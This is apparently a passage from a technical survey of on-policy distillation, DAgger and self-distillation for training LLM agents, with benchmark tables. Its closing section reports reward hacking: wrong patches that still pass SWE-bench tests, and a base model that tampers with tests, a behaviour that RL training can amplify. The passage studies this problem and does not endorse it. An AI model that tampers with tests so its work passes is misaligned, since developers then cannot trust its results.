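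Even when distillation succeeds, the student may only become more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, raised a student's accuracy on recent AIME problems from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. After checking solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. The test favoured the initial student, which got up to 1,024 attempts at the disputed problems while the distilled student got 256. The teacher was also an RL-trained version of the student, so the result is weak evidence about teachers with different abilities. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that ordinary distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every $k$.

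### When single-token scores mislead

A negative score makes the student's token less likely but doesn't identify a better one. Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 90%, the student gives it 0.1%, and both give the rest to the same wrong token. The expected push on the right token's logit is about 0.009, compared with 0.9 under SFT. In a real vocabulary, most of the probability taken from the wrong token goes to other tokens to which the student already gives high probability.

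*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can ruin a student whose teacher ends its answers with a different token. In one batch, the student's end-of-text token scored −22.53, which means the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. Training taught the student to avoid its own end token but not to use the teacher's, so its answers ran on and became repetitive. Once a text repeats itself, the next repetition is easy to predict, so the teacher also gives the student's tokens a high probability and the scores no longer show a problem.

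Cui and colleagues observed a similar collapse with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. After distillation, 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own answers. Thinking Machines Lab had called the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. But the collapse shows that a teacher can give high scores, token by token, to text it would hardly ever write. Leaving out attempts that reached the length limit reduced the repetition and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points.

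Fu and colleagues found another source of false penalties. Two models may split the same characters into different tokens, so the teacher can give a low score to text it would have written itself. They tried ignoring the affected special tokens, and also comparing the models' probabilities over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the one the student chose. The student and teacher both had 7 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

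| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2 |
| Single-token scores | 36.4 |
| Single-token scores, special tokens ignored | 40.7 |
| Several likely tokens | 41.7 |
| Several likely tokens, special tokens ignored | 41.5 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement over plain single-token scores comes from ignoring the special tokens. Li, Zuo and colleagues likewise found that when the student and teacher reasoned alike, comparing up to 64 tokens at each position was no better than scoring one. Comparing more tokens seems to matter most when the models are poorly matched.

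Zhang, Liao and colleagues instead switch to the forward KL at positions where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. This directly raises the probability of those tokens, as SFT does, but at histories the student reached. Across three model sizes, the method beat single-token scoring by 1.4 to 2.5 points on maths and 2.9 to 3.4 points on programming.

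## On-policy distillation over many turns of tool use

Most tests of on-policy distillation have used maths problems, where the student writes one long answer. In agent tasks, the student's actions also change what its tools return. If the student edits the wrong file early on, every later test run reflects that edit, and the teacher scores tokens that follow a history it would rarely have produced itself. The teacher still gives every token a probability, but it may have had little training in recovering from such a mistake.

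### Measuring the drift

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, measured how well a 30-billion-parameter teacher could predict its students' tokens on each turn. Their measure is the teacher's perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\log\mu(y_{t,i}\mid h_{t,i})\Big)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of tokens the student wrote on turn $t$. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were on average as hard to predict as a coin toss. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, perplexity rose steadily from turn to turn, and it fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200.

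They conclude that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable as the interaction goes on. But even a perfect teacher would assign lower probability to the student's tokens if the student were making more mistakes, so high perplexity alone doesn't prove that the feedback is unreliable.

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in the KL between teacher and student in ALFWorld. With students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the KL also grew during training and the success rate fell to almost zero. Other researchers avoided such a collapse with plain distillation from a different teacher, which raised a 0.6-billion-parameter student from 1% to 55% on the same benchmark.

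Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared the histories of student and expert coding agents without relying on token probabilities. They converted the histories into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured the distance between the students' and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly, even though the students had already gone through SFT on the expert's trajectories.

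The turn number may matter only because later turns are more likely to come after a mistake. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found that, in customer-service tasks, the teacher's probability for the student's text drops at the first wrong action, regardless of turn number or trajectory length.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, report the opposite trend. In ALFWorld and in a search task, the KL per token was highest on the first few turns and lower later. In ALFWorld, failed attempts often had a lower KL than successful ones, especially on later turns. They suggest that failed agents fall into loops, which both models find easy to predict. If the context fixes a share $\lambda$ of the next-token probability in the same way for both models, then

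$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\mu) \le (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^{\text{free}}\,\|\,\mu^{\text{free}})$$

where "free" marks what each model would predict for the remaining share. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the measured KL is at most a tenth of the underlying disagreement.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. For example, perplexity rises when the student's choices become more random, but KL doesn't have to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw KL rise too, though, so the choice of measure can't explain everything. A more direct test would compare the teacher's scores on each turn with the effect of the student's actions on its chance of success, as Armandpour and colleagues did for single answers.

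### Choosing which turns to train on

A developer can cut attempts short so that the teacher never scores the late turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues begin with attempts of only a few turns and gradually lengthen them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues instead adjust the limit during training to follow the larger of two numbers: the average turn number, weighted by how much KL each turn contributes, and the turn by which 80% of successful attempts have finished.

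They also change how much each turn counts. The usual loss gives every token the same weight, and many attempts never reach the late turns. In ALFWorld, the first three turns accounted for nearly half of the loss and the deepest third of turns for only about 4%. Their weight for turn $t$ in an attempt of $T$ turns is

$$w_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{n_t}{\sum_u n_u} + \frac{\alpha}{T}$$

and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. If an attempt has one turn of 900 tokens and one of 100, their weights move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each.

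TurnOPD's main benefit is faster training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student in ALFWorld, its two changes together cut training time from 4.42 to 1.93 hours and raised success from 83.0% to 86.3%. Shorter attempts alone saved nearly as much time but left success at 82.8%, while the new weights alone raised it to 85.1%. On the search task, TurnOPD scored slightly lower than plain distillation after the same number of steps (47.2% against 47.8%) but took a third less time.

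*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full attempt and has the teacher decide which turns need correcting. After seeing the tool's reply, the teacher labels each turn "skip", "weak" or "strong", which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. Failed tool calls automatically count as strong. The method multiplies the label's value by the teacher's confidence, which is the average probability of its most likely next token. For example, a "weak" turn with a confidence of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.4. The method then rescales the weights so that the total loss stays about as large as before.

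The extra labels cost teacher compute, so they also tested plain distillation with two attempts per task. The figures are success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

| Student and teacher | Plain distillation | Two attempts per task | Labels only | SAGE-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B from 8B | 56.7% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 61.9% |
| 1.7B from 8B | 61.9% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.6B from 32B | 68.7% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
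| 1.7B from 32B | 74.9% | 72.4% | 79.1% | 73.9% |

SAGE-OPD beat the two-attempt version in every row, by only 0.5 to 5.2 points, where one task is worth 0.75 points. In two rows, using the labels without the confidence weighting scored higher than using them with it. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of reliability, because a teacher can be very confident when the student is stuck in a loop. On search questions, SAGE-OPD's average was within a point of plain distillation's for both students.

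*State-OPD* (2026) gives the teacher the state of the interaction without the student's earlier reasoning, while the student still gets its full history. This may keep the student's confused reasoning from affecting the teacher's predictions, but it can't undo a wrong edit the student has already made.

### Letting the teacher take some turns

The methods so far change which of the student's turns count, but the student still produces the whole attempt. In Guided-OPD, the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, the teacher writes each turn with probability $\beta$ and the student writes it otherwise. Both continue from the same history. The probability falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, following a cosine curve:

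$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\pi\xi)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the fraction of that period completed. The teacher writes 85% of the turns a quarter of the way through and 15% three quarters of the way through. The student acts alone in the last fifth of training, as it will after deployment.

The loss is the reverse KL on the student's turns and the forward KL on the teacher's turns, so the student can also learn useful actions it would rarely try on its own.

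The table shows average success rates across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The TCOD column gives results for the version that gradually lengthens the attempts.

| Student | Plain distillation | TCOD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.3% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| 1.7B | 16.1% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| 4B | 21.1% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

The teacher itself scored 27.7%. Guided-OPD also lowered the teacher's perplexity on every turn, with the largest reductions on later turns.

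For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, lowering $\beta$ linearly gave 17.0%, so most of the gain over plain distillation depended on the shape of the schedule. Keeping $\beta$ fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 gave 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, respectively. Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that if the teacher never withdraws, the student gets too little practice at recovering alone.

Other methods decide when the teacher should intervene based on how the student is doing. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the current KL divergence between the two models to set the probability that the teacher takes over, then reweights the teacher's tokens to correct for the fact that the student didn't generate them. *UOPD* (2026) bases its interventions on how uncertain the teacher is about the student's proposed action. However, neither signal will necessarily trigger an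 intervention if both models are confidently repeating themselves.

### DAgger for language agents

DAgger goes further and also has the teacher correct the turns that the student takes. In the version that Li, Qiang and colleagues adapted for coding agents, each round of training works as follows:

1. The system starts 512 attempts. On each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$ and the student acts otherwise.
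2. At every history, the teacher also writes its own next action. If the student is acting, the tools execute the student's action and the teacher's serves only as a label.
3. The developer drops attempts that end without a valid patch. The remaining ones don't have to pass the tests.
4. The student trains on the teacher's actions with the ordinary SFT loss.

Over the five rounds, $\beta$ was 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The original algorithm also adds each round's data to everything collected before, while this version trains on each new batch in turn.

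In the bug-fixing example, with $\beta = 0.6$ and the untrained base model as the student, 27% of the attempts in DAgger's training data begin with a blind edit (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6), compared with 5% under SFT on the teacher's demonstrations. Under on-policy distillation, the share would start at 60%, but the student would be trained only on scores for its own next action. DAgger trains it on what the teacher would do after the blind edit, which is to fix the bug 70% of the time. However, the teacher has to write a full action on every turn instead of only scoring the student's.

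As with the other methods, the teacher in DAgger may give poor labels when it faces an unfamiliar history. The early rounds reduce this risk by having the teacher take most of the turns.

In a variant modelled on an older algorithm called AggreVaTe, the student takes the first $\kappa$ turns and the teacher completes the attempt. The developer draws $\kappa$ at random between 0 and 40, with larger values becoming more likely as training proceeds. The teacher still labels every history, including those from the student's turns. This gives the teacher many turns in a row to repair the student's mistakes.

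### Expert corrections

In the on-policy expert corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, the student also starts the attempt and an expert takes over, at a random turn up to 30. Unlike the AggreVaTe variant, this method trains only on the expert's turns and keeps only attempts that pass the tests. In one attempt, the student failed for 29 turns to locate a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it.

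The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning, and the expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning on 3,000 full expert trajectories raised the student's score to 36.0%. Fine-tuning instead on a mixture of 961 corrections and 961 full trajectories raised it to 39.0%, and adding about 1,000 more full trajectories to the mixture brought it to 40.0%.

Including the student's own turns in the loss lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, even though every attempt had passed the tests. The developers also removed attempts in which the agent kept repeating an action or reading files. These made up only 3.6% of the data, but leaving them in lowered the score to 36.4%. DAgger's theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to this method, because the expert produces part of every history after the switch.

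The teacher may not need to finish the task. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) had the teacher continue a student's attempt for a few turns, then trained the student on those turns without testing the result. On 70 command-line tasks, a model trained with three-turn continuations scored 5.4 points higher than the best model trained on full demonstrations alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4), and teacher costs were 83% lower. Training with single-turn continuations gave a score 7.8 points lower than with three turns, while having the teacher continue to the end gave about the same score as three turns.

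It also compared short continuations with on-policy distillation in ALFWorld, using a half-billion-parameter student that started with a 71.5% success rate. Three-turn continuations raised this to 77.2% in 0.67 GPU-hours, while distillation never exceeded 72.9%, even after 9.9 GPU-hours. The student may have been too weak to gain much from scores on its own actions, and the experiment used only one teacher-student pair.

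### Four methods on the same software tasks

Li, Qiang and colleagues compared DAgger with GRPO, SFT and on-policy distillation, applying each method to the same two models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model trained for programming. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests. The researchers held out 100 of these tasks for evaluation and also tested on the 466 of 500 SWE-bench Verified issues that ran in their setup.

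| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, AggreVaTe variant | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

The smaller model resolves about 18 more SWE-bench Verified issues when trained with DAgger than with on-policy distillation, and the larger model resolves about 17 more. If we treat the 4B results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.9-point difference runs from about −1.7 to 9.5. Comparing the methods issue by issue would probably narrow this interval. DAgger's lead with both models makes a real advantage more likely, but how large it is remains uncertain.

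The failure types help explain the gains, but they are reported only for the 4-billion-parameter model. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, assigned each failed attempt one main cause. The third column is the share of issues resolved divided by the share of attempts that submitted a patch.

| Training | Submits a patch | Submitted patches that work | Failed patches: wrong solution | Failed patches: wrong file | Failed patches: code doesn't run |
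|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 21% | 74.3% | 21.1% | 6.6% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 22% | 72.3% | 24.9% | 2.8% |
| SFT | 97.6% | 23% | 55.8% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 98.5% | 24% | 63.2% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| DAgger, AggreVaTe variant | 97.2% | 25% | 66.4% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| DAgger | 97.9% | 28% | 64.4% | 19.7% | 15.9% |

SFT and on-policy distillation nearly doubled the share of attempts that end in a patch, but hardly changed the share of patches that work. DAgger raised both. The trained models may have submitted patches for harder issues that the base model abandoned. If so, the third column understates how much their patches improved.

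Without training or after GRPO, about half of the attempts that produced no patch had run out of turns, and 28% to 29% had exceeded the model's context length. After distillation, 44.3% of the attempts without a patch ended in repetitive loops, compared with 30.5% after SFT and 22.7% after DAgger. These figures are based on only about 7 to 11 attempts per method. Most of the SFT and DAgger attempts without a patch had exceeded the context length.

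The methods also trained on different amounts and kinds of data. SFT used 684 teacher trajectories that passed the tests, while distillation and DAgger each used five batches of 512 attempts. In a separate comparison with matched sample counts, the 4-billion-parameter model still did better with DAgger, reaching 26% on 100 of the SWE-bench Verified issues, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. During that training, the SFT model's reverse KL to the teacher on its own histories fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10, which fits the idea that SFT prepares the student poorly for situations its own actions create.

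GRPO's low scores are weak evidence of what RL can achieve on these tasks. GRPO trained on only 293 issues, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Its reward also came only from the tests, whereas the other three methods learned from a much stronger teacher. The teacher attempted each of the 2,338 training issues once and produced 684 passing trajectories, a pass rate of 29%. The two students started at 5% and 2% on held-out issues from the same collection.

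It is also unclear how much DAgger benefits from the student's own histories. The teacher took at least 60% of the turns on average throughout training, so even in the last round a student had only about a one in 10,000 chance of acting alone for ten consecutive turns. Guided-OPD did worse when the teacher stayed involved to the end, but unlike DAgger, it didn't have the teacher write a better action on the student's turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues didn't report a run in which $\beta$ fell to zero.

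DAgger has a practical advantage when the best teacher is a closed model. SFT can learn from such a teacher too, but DAgger was the only method in the comparison that could use one to correct the student in situations the student had created.

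## Learning from written feedback and error messages

When a test fails, the software usually prints details of the failure, which may include the exception, the line that caused it and the value the test expected. RL with a pass/fail reward uses none of this text. On-policy distillation scores every token, but it needs a teacher that is better than the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, which avoids both problems by using the same model, given the feedback, as the teacher.

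### Rescoring an attempt

One round of SDPO works as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question, as in GRPO.
2. The environment runs each attempt and returns its output, such as a division-by-zero error with the line number and the input that triggered it.
3. The software builds a second prompt from the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the question correctly. If another attempt at the same question passed, the prompt includes it as a solution.
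4. The model reads this prompt followed by its original attempt and computes the probability of each token, without writing anything new.
5. An update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

In one example, the model had to write a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its context, the model gave lower probability to the tokens that made the range include n, and its probabilities for most other tokens hardly changed.

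Write $f$ for the feedback, $h_i$ for the history before token $i$, and $q_f(\cdot\mid h_i)$ for the model's next-token distribution when it also sees $f$. SDPO minimises the reverse KL of on-policy distillation, with $q_f$ as the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\|\,q_f(\cdot\mid h_i)\big)$$

The target is therefore the model's own distribution conditioned on the feedback. With $q_f$ and the histories held fixed, the update is a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ gets an advantage $A_i(v)$, not only the token the student wrote:

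$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \sum_i\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid h_i)\,A_i(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h_i), \qquad A_i(v) = \log\frac{q_f(v\mid h_i)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid h_i)}$$

In practice, the software compares only the 20 to 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest. If the student and teacher share weights, the advantage $A_i(v)$ is nonzero only where the feedback changes a token's probability.

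Suppose the agent in the bug-fixing example edits blind and fails. The error message then raises the model's probability of reading the file first from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers its probability of editing blind from 0.6 to 0.3. The blind edit scores $\ln(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$. Reading scores $\ln(0.7/0.4) = +0.56$, although the agent didn't read the file in this attempt.

"Conditioned on the feedback" here means that the feedback is in the prompt. The prompt presents the error message as the result of an earlier failure and asks for a correct solution, so the quality of the target depends on how well the model can interpret the message. Strictly conditioning on the event that an attempt produces this error would instead make the mistake more likely, since attempts containing the mistake are the ones that produce the error.

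### Results on agent tasks

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents in τ-bench's retail tasks and in WebShop. In the simplest version, the teacher sees the tool's reply to the action it is scoring.

This can penalise the wrong part of the agent's output. In one case, the agent called a tool that looks up customers by name and invented the name instead of asking for it. The tool replied only that it found no such user. The teacher mainly penalised the invented name, although the agent's first mistake was choosing that tool. Across all turns with a wrong tool choice, only 2.2% of the disagreement between student and teacher fell on the tool's name.

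Their own method, HINT, has the model read the whole attempt and its result afterwards and write a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher sees the diagnosis for the turn it is scoring, but no later actions. The share of disagreement on the tool's name rose to 37.6%. The figures below are success rates in percent:

| Training | τ-bench retail, 4B | WebShop, 4B | τ-bench retail, 30B | WebShop, 30B |
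|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| Teacher sees the tool's reply | 30.4 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 44.3 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 65.0 | 47.9 | 76.3 |
| HINT | 34.9 | 68.8 | 50.1 | 79.9 |

Tool replies alone helped, but much less than GRPO's pass/fail reward. HINT beat GRPO by only 1.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, where GRPO's standard deviation across three runs was 1.1 points. HINT's clearer advantage is efficiency, since it needed one attempt per task instead of eight, and 4.87 GPU-hours instead of 9.60.

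*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason why raw tool replies help so little. On τ-bench, its 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 29.4% of tasks after self-distillation. The teacher, which could see the replies, succeeded in only 30.1%, so the student had little to learn from it. Adding a second loss that trains the model to predict tool replies, which most methods do not train on, raised the teacher's success rate to 46.7% and the student's to 38.7%. Training the model to predict replies without self-distillation lowered its success rate from 27.2% before training to 20.1%.

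The combined method, SELF, also did well on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks before training, 25.0% after SDPO, 32.1% after GRPO and 35.7% after SELF, which, unlike GRPO, used no rewards.

### Results on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues ran their main experiment on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests hidden during training, so the result is better evidence of how fast the model learns these problems than of its general programming ability.

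They also varied what the teacher sees. A "solution" here is a passing attempt by the model itself.

| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Error output and solution | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Error output, solution and the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

SDPO did no better than GRPO when the teacher saw only error messages, although GRPO's 41.2% comes from a slightly longer run. Most of SDPO's lead appeared when the teacher saw both kinds of information. Adding the original attempt to the prompt hurt performance because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt. The teacher's new answers produced the same output as the failed attempt 30% of the time when the prompt included it, compared with 10% when it didn't.

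SDPO's gain over GRPO came partly from the information in the feedback and partly from scoring each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores in each attempt into a single number, SDPO still beat GRPO, but it did better with a separate score for each token.

Written feedback also provides a signal before the first success, when GRPO has none. On nine problems that the base model almost never solved, SDPO trained on one problem at a time and found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. The teacher's scores were useful even though it solved almost none of these problems at first. On average, however, independent sampling needed only about 1.2 times as many attempts as SDPO.

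SDPO's advantage over GRPO was less consistent on a task where the model reads a description of the tools and writes a single tool call. This task returns only pass or fail, so the teacher's extra information came from other attempts that passed. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored higher with SDPO than with GRPO (68.5% versus 67.7%), but Olmo3-7B scored lower (62.1% versus 65.0%).

### Training on revised attempts

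A developer can also have the model write new attempts with the feedback in its prompt, keep the ones that pass, and fine-tune the model on them with the feedback removed from the prompt. This is rejection sampling from the model prompted with feedback. As with SFT on demonstrations, the model can learn a solution that it would almost never write unaided, but it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

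Rescoring has done better in experiments so far. On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8%, while SFT on successful revisions reached 42.7% and needed twice as many generated attempts for the same number of steps. The revisions all came from the initial model, while SDPO's teacher improved during training, so fresher data may explain some of the gap.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison by running SFT on the corrected actions from their diagnoses. This brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 29.1% on τ-bench and 46.7% on WebShop, well below HINT. SFT trains the student to copy a correction even when it is wrong, whereas in rescoring a wrong correction only shifts the teacher's probabilities on one turn. Developers can also combine both kinds of practice, as in Song and Zheng's RLTF-SD, which trains on revisions guided by a critique alongside RL over several turns.

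### Advice from a stronger model

The feedback can also come from a separate model that the student consults during the task. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the student can send a free-form question to an adviser, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at any point. The adviser replies in text but takes no actions in the task itself. The method doesn't need the adviser's token probabilities, so the adviser can be a closed model.

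The software stores attempts in which the student consulted the adviser and succeeded. The student then tries the same task alone. A copy of the student that can see the stored attempt, including the adviser's replies, scores each token of the new attempt. The score is the usual difference in log-probabilities, clipped to a fixed range. Training adds this score to ordinary RL on the task reward.

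Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task, including shopping, coding and web design. The average scores on 640 test tasks, with no adviser available, were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3 |
| RL with an adviser, no distillation | 47.5 |
| Best of five other methods for closed teachers | 51.2 |
| RL and distillation from the student's own unaided successes | 52.1 |
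| RL without an adviser | 54.2 |
| RL with an adviser, then SFT in place of distillation | 55.4 |
| Full method | 59.8 |
| The adviser itself | 80.7 |

Throughout training, the SFT variant applied its loss to the student's own turns in successful attempts in which it had consulted the adviser. The model trained with an adviser but without distillation scored 62.4 when it could still ask for advice, so it had learned to rely on the adviser. The full method scored 61.4 with advice, only 1.6 points more than without it.

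Luo and colleagues tested whether the adviser's words mattered by deleting them from the stored attempts, which lowered the score to 56.9. Replacing them instead with advice about another task lowered it to 54.6. If we treat the test results as independent samples, the margin of error on such differences is about 5 points, so the effect of deleting the words is uncertain. Removing distillation lowered the score by 12.3 points, which is a much clearer effect.

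The gains carried over to other agent benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 23.1% to 28.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 11.2% to 16.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, using only tasks that need no network access.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

A teacher that can see the solution doesn't have to look for it, but the student still does. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in file A or file B. A teacher that has seen the solution opens the right file 90% of the time, searches the project first 9% of the time and opens the wrong file 1% of the time. The student can't match both versions of the teacher, because it doesn't know which file contains the bug. Write $c$ for the hidden information. The policy with the lowest average reverse KL is

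$$\pi^*(a\mid h) \propto \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_c[\log q_c(a\mid h)]\big)$$

In the example, this policy opens each of the two files 34% of the time and searches 32% of the time. A student that used to search first in 80% of attempts would learn to guess a file in 68% of them, and half of those guesses would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they showed the teacher another model's complete successful attempt. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate fell from 27.2% to 22.5% on τ-bench and from 21.8% to 17.4% on WebShop, leaving it below the untrained model on both benchmarks. They argue that the teacher rewarded actions for matching the demonstration, whether or not those actions suited the student's situation. Guo and colleagues found a similar fall on AppWorld, from 22.6% to 19.0%, when their 8-billion-parameter model's teacher saw the correct outcome. Their τ-bench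 figures for this kind of training are identical to Liu and colleagues', so the two sets of figures probably aren't independent.

In maths, the student can learn to check its work less. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", in a 7-billion-parameter model's responses. The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per response when working alone and 8.8 when it could see a full solution. The average response length fell from 13,054 tokens to 1,873.

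Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions of each kind. Training on solutions written without the answer in view lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on those written with the answer in view lowered it to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions also lowered the score, by about 40%. They also penalised the ten words during GRPO. Performance fell again, though by less, which suggests that losing expressions of doubt causes part of the damage.

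The harm depends on how varied the tasks are. SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers when trained on up to 128 problems, but it fell behind GRPO when trained on 512. Short, confident answers may be enough for a few familiar kinds of problem, which could explain why SDPO did well on LiveCodeBench's 131 problems.

The problem also occurs when the teacher is a separate model. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found that showing the teacher the solution lowered the student's scores and shortened its reasoning.

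One repair is to show the teacher less. When Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution and kept only the final write-up, SDPO did less damage, but the model still scored below its starting point. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 3.7 to 5.0 points and did worse than showing an unrelated problem with its solution. HINT's diagnoses are a more useful way to reveal less, because they explain what was wrong with an action without showing what came next. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, also attributes the damage to the kind of hidden information used, not to self-distillation itself.

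Complete solutions aren't always harmful. Luo and colleagues showed the teacher whole successful attempts, and the student still improved. The student had produced those attempts itself, with advice, and was also trained on the task reward. Either difference could explain why their agents improved while those of Liu and colleagues got worse, but no experiment has tested the two separately.

### When the model misreads the feedback

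Self-distillation also fails if the model can't work out what the feedback means. In tests by Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. For a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, combining the two methods' advantages, with weights of 0.9 for GRPO and 0.1 for SDPO, worked much better than SDPO alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same mixture was slightly worse than SDPO alone.

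Models often misread feedback, even when they benefit from it. One of the researchers on HINT checked 75 of the model's diagnoses by hand and judged 59% correct, 9% partly correct and 32% wrong or useless. The model tended to attribute an earlier mistake to the most recent turn, or to criticise an action using information that arrived only after the action was taken. HINT still improved the agent, presumably because the correct diagnoses outweighed the wrong ones.

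A verifier can limit the damage from a misreading. Song and Zheng describe SGSD, a method that reverses the teacher's guidance when it supports a failed attempt or opposes a successful one. Another method, RLSD, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to make an attempt's tokens more or less likely, and uses the teacher's scores only to set the size of each token's change. Both methods depend on the verifier being right.

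## How a verifier's mistakes enter the trained behaviour

Verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. Weak tests accept broken programs, and a checker that compares text can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. One audit sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 28.5% of them an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected maths answers were correct. Rejection sampling and RL train the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, even where the developer would disagree with the verifier.

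### Tampering that the tests sometimes catch

The base model in the bug-fixing example tampers with the test in 10% of attempts. If all of these tampered attempts pass, their share rises to 25% in both the filtered target and the tilted target at $\beta = 0.1$, and the reward alone does not push RL to reduce it.

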